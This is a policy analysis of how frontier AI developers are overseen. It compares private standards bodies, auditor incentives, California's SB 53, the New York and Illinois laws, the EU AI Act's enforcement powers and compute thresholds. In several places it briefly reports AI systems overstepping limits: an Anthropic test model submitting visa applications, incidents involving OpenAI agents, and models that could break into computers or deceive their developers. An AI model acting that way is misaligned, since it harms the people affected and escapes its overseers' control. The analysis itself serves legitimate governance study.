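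The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Kahn that he understood the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsion. Hassabis's condition for compulsion, that the tests be "effective and robust", could let companies delay it by arguing that the tests were not ready. A deadline set by law would pressure them to improve the tests. Hassabis told Axios for *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he wanted the body running before the end of the year. The White House signed its voluntary accord in September instead.

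The Treasury's plan is harder to assess because the administration has not published it. In July, a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal (2026) said that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. It was unclear then who would pay for the regulator or what it would test. Gadinis wrote in September that it would report to a Treasury official, so the plan may have changed. Thomas doubts that the SEC is the right supervisor, because it knows a great deal about self-regulatory organisations but lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help make a biological weapon. He would build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing body in the Commerce Department.

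Anthropic would give private organisations a narrower job. Under the option Amodei included in his legislative principles, government-licensed evaluators would test the models, while an agency kept the power to block them. The evaluators would measure the danger but would not decide how much of it the public should tolerate. This division seems sensible, but the private evaluators may not be needed. In response to a developer's framework that relied on private assessors, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories. A government team could test all their models, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of evaluators.

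Gadinis proposes an independent board rather than an agency or a body like FINRA. The board would write a standard for frontier developers, and a corps of auditors would check that each developer had met it. He models the board on the body that writes international accounting standards, so the last row of the table describes how that body works.

| Design | Who pays | Who appoints | Who may block a release | Who may appeal |
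|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA (brokers) | Member firms | Members elect some governors; the board appoints the rest | Does not review products, but can expel a firm | The firm, to the SEC and then a court |
| Google's FARO | Industry | Mixed board; method of selection open | No express power; the developer attests | No procedure described |
| Hassabis's standards body | Mostly industry | Board to include independent experts; method open | The body, once a pass becomes compulsory | No procedure described |
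| Treasury plan | Unclear in July | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Anthropic's licensed evaluators | Developers | Government licenses the evaluators | A government agency | The developer, presumably to a court |
| Gadinis's model (accounting) | A separate foundation | Trustees whom public regulators approve | Nobody; auditors report on compliance | No ruling on a release to appeal |

Thomas, who had proposed a FINRA-style body in April, specifies much of what Google and Hassabis leave open. A developer could appeal to the private body's board, then to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. If the private body failed to write a rule that the agency had requested, the agency could write its own. Without that threat, an industry that writes its own rules may do only the minimum.

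His plan for the board is more questionable. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three, but each new independent member would need the support of a majority of each group. Thomas hopes this will produce members the companies respect, but it would also let the companies reject anyone they expected to be strict. A developer could also contest a refusal as far as federal court, while the hospital could not contest an approval.

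### How accounting standards became independent

Gadinis prefers a private board because the president can now dismiss the heads of nearly all federal agencies. He thinks accounting solved a similar problem. Investors cannot compare companies that each define profit for themselves, and governments are reluctant to let foreign officials write the definition.

In 1973 professional accounting bodies from several countries set up the International Accounting Standards Committee in London. Gadinis describes it as a club for its first 25 years. The committee wanted recognition in the world's largest capital market, which the SEC refused to grant unless the organisation changed.

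In 2001, a new standard-setting board replaced the committee. Its members worked full time, cut ties with their firms and drew their salaries from a foundation they did not control, so a member who wrote an unpopular standard no longer had to go back to an employer whose clients disliked it.

That left the board independent of the industry but answerable to almost nobody. In 2009 a monitoring board of public authorities, including the SEC and the European Commission, took on a supervisory role. Gadinis describes its power as a veto over who sits on the standard-setting board. More precisely, it approves the foundation's trustees, who appoint the standard-setters, so officials are two steps removed from any particular rule. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards. The United States has a similar board of its own.

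The history supports Gadinis's claim that a private standard-setter can break away from the industry that created it. But the break took 28 years and happened because a regulator could withhold something valuable. An AI standards board would need comparable pressure from the start, such as a law barring unaudited models from the market.

The International Accounting Standards Board was independent of accountants, but governments could still put pressure on it. In October 2008, as banks reported enormous losses, European leaders threatened to rewrite a rule on how banks valued their assets. The board relaxed the rule within days and skipped its normal public consultation. A president could put similar pressure on an AI standards board by threatening to stop recognising its standards, even without the power to dismiss its members.

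AI standards would also differ in subject from accounting standards, which mostly tell accountants how to describe past events consistently. An AI standard would have to set how strong the evidence of danger must be before a company holds back a model that might shut down a hospital network. Full-time experts can interpret test results, but whether a 1% chance of catastrophe is acceptable is a political judgement, and a board two steps removed from any elected official has a weak claim to make it.

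### California's register of verifiers

California has started with the auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. A week later, Gadinis summed them up by saying that the state had "registered the inspectors", and asked what standards they were inspecting against.

The first law, SB 813, adds a chapter on independent verification organisations to California's Government Code (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). It directs the state's Government Operations Agency to set requirements for choosing and regulating them. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis, written before the bill's final passage, a verification organisation is an AI auditor that the agency has designated for its demonstrated expertise. It must be able to judge whether systems "substantially exceed minimum compliance requirements", follow emerging best practice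 and achieve results that promote safety. It may audit a model for compliance with state law or assess it against an "advanced safety standard".

The companion law, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors. People and organisations that offer or conduct AI audits will have to register, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. CIO Dive reports that the registry comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. California reserves the title of verification organisation for those that the agency selects.

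Developers have more freedom. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls the bill's framework voluntary, so a company can apparently choose not to use a verifier. Gadinis was also a little early, since SB 813 does not take effect until 1 January 2027. His question has a partial answer, because the definitions refer to a minimum standard set by the agency or by statute. If the agency sets a demanding standard, customers and insurers may start to insist on verification, but if it sets a weak one, a developer could advertise a designated verifier's approval of a model that few independent experts would consider safe.

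### Nuclear plants and the 737 MAX

Two older American industries show how differently private oversight can turn out.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year the utilities that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes engineers borrowed from other utilities. The team watches the operators at work and grades the plant. INPO discloses the grades at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives, where a bad grade is deeply embarrassing. The plants' mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

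Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to less than one by the end of the 1990s. INPO deserves only part of the credit, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, also tightened its rules after the accident. The NRC keeps inspectors at every plant and can shut a plant down.

Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, suggests how much INPO needed that power. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's study of INPO, describes how its reviewers criticised the plant for years while the owner did little. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. Peer pressure worked once the plant was shut and losing money. INPO sent the owner's directors a scathing assessment, and the company's chairman and president both left.

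The system has also failed. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor, a problem that both INPO and the NRC had missed.

Amodei modelled his plan for AI on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it authorises some of a manufacturer's own employees to do much of the checking. They legally work for the FAA, but the manufacturer pays them and decides on their promotions. Air safety improved greatly for decades while this system was in place.

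Boeing's 737 MAX exposed the weakness of this arrangement. The aircraft had new software that could automatically push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people.

A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that some Boeing employees who represented the FAA had known of problems but not reported them to the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure. But Boeing's concealment does not fully explain the FAA's decisions. After the first crash, the agency's own analysts estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over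 the life of the fleet, yet the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

The largest difference between the two cases is that INPO's reviews supplemented the NRC's inspections, whereas Boeing's employees did work that the FAA would otherwise have done. Federal inspectors could therefore still find problems that INPO missed, but the FAA often had no other source of information when Boeing's representatives kept quiet. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, Steele (2026) similarly concludes from the history of finance that self-regulators can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

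Who employed the reviewers also mattered. An engineer on loan to INPO works for a different utility from the one under review, and that employer gains nothing from a favorable report. A Boeing engineer who delayed the 737 MAX was delaying their own employer's plane while the company was losing orders to Airbus. American utilities in the 1980s mostly had local monopolies, so they could share embarrassing lessons without losing customers. They also believed another meltdown anywhere might close all their plants.

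A catastrophe caused by one AI developer's model might well bring harsh regulation for all of them, so they have a reason to care about each other's safety. But they compete about as fiercely as Boeing and Airbus, and a reviewer borrowed from a rival would see valuable secrets. Thomas expects rivalry to help, because each company will want the regulator to scrutinise the others. Rivalry may help, but companies that must regulate each other for years can also learn to go easy on each other.

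On this evidence, Google's FARO would share the FAA's weakness in its early years, because its auditors would depend on documents that the developer supplies. The body Hassabis proposes would gather its own evidence by running tests. Neither would be backed by a regulator like the NRC unless Congress created one. CAISI is the obvious candidate, but its director left in July after about three months in the job, as Kahn reports.

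### Who pays the auditor

Each company that signed the White House accord will choose and pay its own external auditor, which gives even an honest auditor a financial reason to be lenient. If an auditor earns $10 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the work for ten years, a harsh report that loses the client costs it up to $100 million, while a lenient one costs it nothing unless somebody finds out.

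Random assignment removes much of this incentive. If a public body drew the evaluator by lot each year from four qualified firms, each firm would have a one-in-four chance of next year's contract regardless of what it wrote this year. Pielemeier and colleagues found that Anthropic's plan has the most detailed provisions on assessors' independence, including random assignment.

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other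 engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their emissions.

The experiment is strong evidence that auditors respond to who hires them and who checks them. It does not isolate the effect of random assignment, because the researchers changed several things at once. The accounting profession, which Gadinis uses as his model, has adopted only some of these remedies. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect auditors and barred them from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, but companies still choose and pay their auditors.

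A central fund is easy to arrange for AI. Thomas would raise the money through a charge on companies that supply computing power, so that no developer could threaten to withhold the money. Finding enough independent evaluators is harder. Only a few organisations can test a frontier model properly, and if their staff all hope to work for the same five developers, choosing among them by lottery would leave much of the conflict of interest in place. Banning evaluators from joining a developer for a year or two after testing its models would help, but would also make them harder to recruit.

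Repeating measurements would also be harder. In Gujarat, a second engineer could climb the same chimney and take another reading. A second team could rerun the hacking tests on the hospital model and catch an evaluator who had skipped some of them, but it could not show that an honest evaluator had underestimated the chance of a disaster, because no one can measure that probability.

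## What the law requires of frontier developers now

No American or European statute in force in December 2026 requires developers to get permission before they release a frontier model. If a developer this month released a model that might help someone shut down a hospital network, it would have to publish some documents, and European officials could later make it withdraw the model.

Two laws matter most today. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, both modelled on California's law, take effect on 1 January 2027.

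| What a public body may do | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn about risks and incidents | Published framework, report on each new frontier model, incident reports within 15 days | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Published framework, incident reports, yearly independent audit from 2028 | Technical documents on request, reports of serious incidents |
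| Question the developer | Only through the attorney general's ordinary powers | Through a new state office and the attorney general | Mainly through the independent auditor | Demand information and test the model |
| Fine | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeats | Civil penalties, higher for repeats | Up to 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
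| Order changes | No express power | No express power | No express power | Yes |
| Block a release | No | No | No | No approval beforehand, but can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

### California's law and the states that followed

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its main duties apply to frontier developers whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

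California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The duty to follow it matters more, because a company can quietly break a voluntary framework, but the state's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks the one it published. A developer may still weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

A large developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role outside evaluators played in them. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

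A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, covering deaths or injuries from stolen models or a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A model that broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody might not qualify. The public does not see the reports, and from 2027 will get only an anonymised yearly summary.

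SB 53 also protects employees who work on safety and warn the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. At Anthropic, no outsider has a right to be told about a dispute over a release, so a protected employee may be the state's best chance of learning about one in time.

The hospital case exposes a gap in the law. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. In the hospital case, a person of modest skill directs the attack, so a developer could argue that SB 53 does not require its framework to address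 it. The large developers' frameworks do generally address cyberattacks by people, but the developers included them voluntarily.

Governor Gavin Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York and Illinois have treated it as one. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

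New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million and adopted California's $500 million revenue test. The final law also leaves out third-party audits and whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and it charges large developers for the cost of overseeing them. According to the law firm Davis Polk, a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act. This will give New York permanent staff to supervise these companies, which may matter more than the size of the fines.

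From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. No other state imposes this duty, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls it a significant step beyond the other two laws. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that New York dropped its own audit clause after months of heavy industry influence, and that Illinois passed one against a fierce technology lobby that Anthropic and OpenAI did not join.

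Like the audit in the White House accord, the Illinois audit will cover only whether a developer meets its own standards. But Illinois will require the audit by law.

### What the European Commission can do

The AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on providers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the Commission can add smaller models it considers comparably capable. Providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the systemic risks they find. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

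The European rules cover the hospital attack much better than the Californian ones do. The code of practice that accompanies the Act requires every signatory to assess the risk that its models will help with cyberattacks, whoever directs them. It also requires a first report within two days when an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes the Commission's new powers. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information, and Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and obtain access to do so. Under Article 93 it can require corrective measures, including restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, and under Article 101 it can impose fines. Together, these powers provide every element of public accountability as Bovens defines it. In the hospital case, the Commission could ask for the developer's test reports, run its own tests, tell the company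 to add safeguards and, if the danger were serious enough, take the model off the European market.

The Commission has begun using the first of these powers. On 24 August its AI Office sent formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk. Mätzler, whose law firm represents some of the providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests are less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients but dates the requests to 1 September.

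After the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents. So far, the requests for information appear to be its only formal use of its powers over these models.

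The AI Office may struggle to use its other powers quickly. Its unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post. The AI Office has since opened channels for whistleblowers, for companies that build on other firms' models, and for complaints from the public. According to 高, any person or organisation can file a complaint, so a European hospital could at least bring its fears to a regulator, an option that no other law described here gives it.

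A recall also has practical limits. The Commission can evaluate a model before release (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), but the developer doesn't have to wait for the result. A recall will not recover copies that people have already downloaded. It would also apply only in the EU, so an attacker elsewhere could still use the model to shut down a hospital in Lyon even if the company complied fully.

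### Whether the fines are large enough to matter

SB 53's full duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a $1 million penalty would take less than 0.2% of a year's revenue from any of them. The penalty is trivial for the leading developers. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it takes in $1 million in about 13 minutes and the $3 million that New York will be able to charge a repeat offender in about 40 minutes.

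The penalties apply to each violation, so a company that broke several duties could owe several million dollars. Even a hundred violations would cost $100 million, a twentieth of what the hospital model would earn. Developers that obey SB 53 probably do so because being caught breaking it would embarrass them, or because they had already planned to do most of what it requires.

European fines can be much larger. Alphabet's revenue in 2025 was a little over $400 billion, so its maximum fine would be about $12 billion, six times the $2 billion that the hospital model would earn. A developer with yearly revenue of $40 billion could owe $1.2 billion, which is less than the model would earn. The Commission bases the fine on the previous year's revenue, which is much lower than current revenue for companies growing this fast.

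Regulators' power to withdraw a model may deter a specialised AI developer more than the fine does. A fine of $1.2 billion would still leave it $800 million ahead, but losing the European market a month after launch could cost it more than that and would frighten its customers elsewhere.

### Models below the threshold

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations in training (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Some of these were among the most capable models available at release. Developers usually keep such figures secret from competitors, and outsiders had generally assumed the figures were higher.

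The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a discussion on the forum LessWrong (backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*). SB 53 counts that stage too, so most of this year's Claude models are not frontier models under California law. They would not be under the New York and Illinois laws either, which use essentially the same definition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one template.

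Anthropic as a company still becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts to train a single model above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in the LessWrong discussion that "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded it. If they did, Anthropic must publish a framework and protect its whistleblowers. But the framework, the reports it must publish at release, and its notices to the state about incidents have to cover only its frontier models.

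If the developer trained the hospital model with 6 × 10^25 operations, it could release the model in California without publishing any of the test results. SB 53 would not require a report if the developer later lost control of the model and it injured someone. In the EU, the same model would be at six times the threshold for systemic risk, and all the duties would apply. Claude models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations are covered by the European rules but not the American ones. A model trained with fewer operations could fall outside both, unless the Commission designated it.

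Anthropic publishes a system card for its models anyway. The gap matters more for a developer that would rather not publish one. It also makes enforcement depend on a number that only the developer knows.

Anthropic wants lawmakers to close this gap. Co-founder Sam McCandlish argued on the same day that a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs can miss capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)). Anthropic supported SB 53, which uses the 10^26 threshold, but since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

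David Sacks opposes the lower threshold. He puts the leading frontier models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times higher, and warns that the rule would burden small developers and favour rich ones (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)). He wrote that compliance costs are fixed and that "big labs can absorb" them (quoted in VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026)). Kaplan's disclosure weakens his claim about computing power, since some frontier models evidently need far less than he assumed. His concern about small developers is a fair objection to a rule based on computing power alone, but it has less force against a rule that also exempts companies below a revenue limit, as the main duties in all three state laws do.

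A threshold of 10^25 operations would become outdated as methods improve. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about two years. Lawmakers would have to keep lowering the threshold to keep covering the same capability, and each time they would cover more companies whose models are behind the frontier.

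Newsom made a related objection when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He said a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely and to hire outside auditors, and it would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) describes as the milder successor. SB 53 dropped the ban on dangerous releases but kept a threshold based on size.

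*California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes.

Regulators could measure something other than computing power. OpenAI has suggested perplexity, a way of expressing pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, partly because it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with identical loss could differ greatly in their ability to attack a hospital. Testing for that ability directly would be better, but regulators must first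 choose which models to test, and computing power is still a reasonable way to do that.

### Federal orders without a federal law

Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models, so federal policy consists mostly of presidential orders and voluntary agreements. President Biden's order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and the results of their safety tests, to the government. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

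CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, can neither compel developers to submit their models nor stop a release. OpenAI wants CAISI to become the government's central testing body, but Pielemeier and colleagues observe that OpenAI does not address whether CAISI should be able to halt a release. Meta rejects review before release and would instead give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training.

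Trump's June 2026 order on testing was also voluntary. Another order accompanied the White House accord in September, when the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

Ten days later the administration sounded very different. After an Anthropic test model had submitted 20 visa applications, Trump's Super Intelligence Force called its demand that all AI companies report incidents "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement.

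This is probably not a legal obligation. The statement cites no statute and mentions no penalty. It relies on the government's responsibility to protect its systems and on the memorandum that the companies signed in September, which has no legal force. A president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to give orders to private companies, as the Supreme Court held in 1952 when it stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills. The administration could perhaps have invoked the Defense Production Act, as Biden did, but it did not.

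Other laws might apply to particular incidents. Breaking into a government computer, for example, is a federal crime, but prosecutors generally have to prove intent, and it is unclear whose intent counts when nobody told the model to break in. The visa case apparently involved no break-in, since the form was open to everyone.

The companies may well comply anyway. The government is a large customer, and this summer it restricted individual models from Anthropic and OpenAI even though no statute sets a test for releases. A company that ignored the task force would take a considerable risk. But it would have trouble working out exactly what the task force required it to report, by when and to whom. SB 53 specifies all three. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the task force later urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies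 that report critical incidents. If so, it has found it easier to reward companies for reporting than to penalize those that don't.

### Bills in Congress and the dispute over preemption

Several members of Congress have proposed replacing these arrangements with a statute. In September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. A single violation that lasted a year could cost about $91 million, which is far more than SB 53 allows but far less than the EU allows.

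Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal went further in 2025 with a bill that would make developers of advanced systems submit to tests run by the Department of Energy. Developers that refused would be barred from deploying the system and fined at least $1 million a day. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed halting the construction of new AI data centres until Congress enacts safeguards. A milder 2023 bill, co-sponsored by John Thune, now the Senate's Republican leader, would have required makers of the riskiest systems to certify their own compliance with federal standards. It expired with that Congress.

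Anthropic's leaked draft bill would let the government block a model only above the levels of damage and casualties that SB 53 uses to define catastrophic risk (TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026)). In SB 53, those thresholds determine which risks a company has to write about. It makes sense to demand more evidence before blocking a product than before requiring a report, so the draft's critics have a stronger case against its requirement that danger be "imminent" than against its thresholds.

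None of these proposals had become law by early December, partly because of a dispute over preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Supporters want Congress to preempt state laws so that developers face one national set of rules. Models cross state borders as soon as they go online, and a company cannot sensibly train one version for Illinois and another for New York. Levi and colleagues warn of an "emerging patchwork" of state laws.

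State laws on frontier models so far differ only slightly. The three states use the same threshold for computing power and the same revenue test, and New York amended its law largely to match California's. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The remaining differences, such as incident-reporting deadlines of 72 hours and 15 days, are easy to manage because a company that meets the strictest deadline will usually meet the others. California and New York also let officials accept compliance with a suitable federal rule in place of the states' own incident reports.

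The better argument for preemption is that California's law affects how companies build products for everybody, while most Americans can't vote in California. By the same reasoning, though, the decision belongs to Congress, and preemption without a federal standard would leave developers answerable to no elected officials. The Senate seemed to agree in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

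Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so his December 2025 order relied on Justice Department lawsuits and the threat of reduced federal broadband funding, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act days later, and Illinois passed a stricter law the following summer.

The developers disagree about whether federal law should preempt state AI laws. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Anthropic opposes preemption unless a federal law at least matches its own proposal. OpenAI favors what it calls "reverse federalism," in which states build up compatible laws as a bridge to a national standard while the federal government handles national security. Google seems to defer to the federal government on national security without taking an explicit position on preemption.

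### Lawsuits by state attorneys general

State attorneys general can act against an AI developer without a new AI law, because every state already bans deceptive business practices. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press, the eight states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI calls its protections for young users "industry-leading". The courts have not yet ruled on the allegations.

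These suits could cost a developer far more than SB 53. California's general law against unfair competition, for instance, allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of a million misled customers as one violation, the total could reach $2.5 billion, although judges have wide discretion over how to count. A court can also order a company to change its product, which SB 53 does not expressly authorize. During the case, the state can demand internal documents and question executives under oath, so it may learn things that a developer would not disclose in a safety framework.

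A consumer-protection suit works best when the company has made a misleading promise to its customers. In the hospital example, an attorney general would have a good case if the developer advertised the model as secure while its own testers believed otherwise, but a much weaker one if the developer had published their doubts and sold the model anyway. The hospital also would not be a typical victim in such a suit, because it never bought the product or relied on the advertisement.

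The suits against tobacco companies show how much this kind of accountability can achieve and how long it can take. Mississippi was the first state to sue, in May 1994. In November 1998 the largest companies settled with 46 states, agreeing to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to restrict their advertising. They kept selling cigarettes throughout the litigation, and the health damage the states sued over had built up for decades before the suits began.

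## Whether a company's mission holds against its investors

Until a court or regulator acts, the public depends on directors being willing to give up revenue for safety. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they put humanity's benefit first. Some scholars who doubt this expect directors to give in gradually to financial pressure, while others fear that directors will defend the mission so rigidly that they ruin investors and damage the mission itself.

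### How a mission wears away

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to abandon social commitments over time. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains their reasoning. They reject Friedman's doctrine because governments cannot regulate every externality perfectly, and because it is often cheaper for a company to avoid harm than for anyone else to repair it. They think companies should serve everything their shareholders care about, which may include clean air as well as profit, but that the stock market can thwart shareholders' good intentions.

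Suppose a careful developer worth $100 billion refuses to release a model that might help someone shut down a hospital network. Releasing it would add $1 billion to the company's value, so a bidder who plans to release it offers $101 billion. Someone with $10,000 of stock would gain $100 by accepting. They might give up $5,000 to stop the release if the decision were theirs alone. But refusing the offer makes sense only if their shares have at least a 2% chance of deciding the outcome, and they own just one ten-millionth of the company. So they sell, as do thousands of others who would have stopped the release if they could.

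Directors who see such a bid coming may release the model themselves to keep their jobs. Many directors also mistakenly believe that the law requires them to maximise profit, so a company can drift from its mission even without a bid.

Founders can block a takeover by moving votes from ordinary shareholders to themselves or to a foundation, and both OpenAI and Anthropic took votes away from investors. The Harvard chapter argues that this defended them against the wrong people. Neither company had many public shareholders at the time, but both depended on what the chapter calls "superstakeholders", engineers and suppliers of computing power who were hard to replace and held large stakes in future profits.

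Salaried employees usually prefer a stable company, because they lose their jobs if it fails and gain little if it does very well. Shares give them a reason to take risks, and AI engineers have little to fear from failure because other companies would hire them at once. Start-ups pay in shares because they do not have enough cash. Microsoft was both an investor in OpenAI and its main supplier, and much of its investment apparently came as credits for its cloud computers. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

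One remedy in the chapter is to give staff more shares if the company meets safety targets over about three years. But a board that had itself drifted from the mission would be a poor judge of whether the company had met them, and some dangers might appear only after the staff had collected their shares. Another remedy is a low-interest loan that turns into stock if the founders abandon the mission, which would shrink everyone else's stake. But few lenders would accept a low return on billions of dollars for the sake of the mission.

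### Guardians whom investors cannot remove

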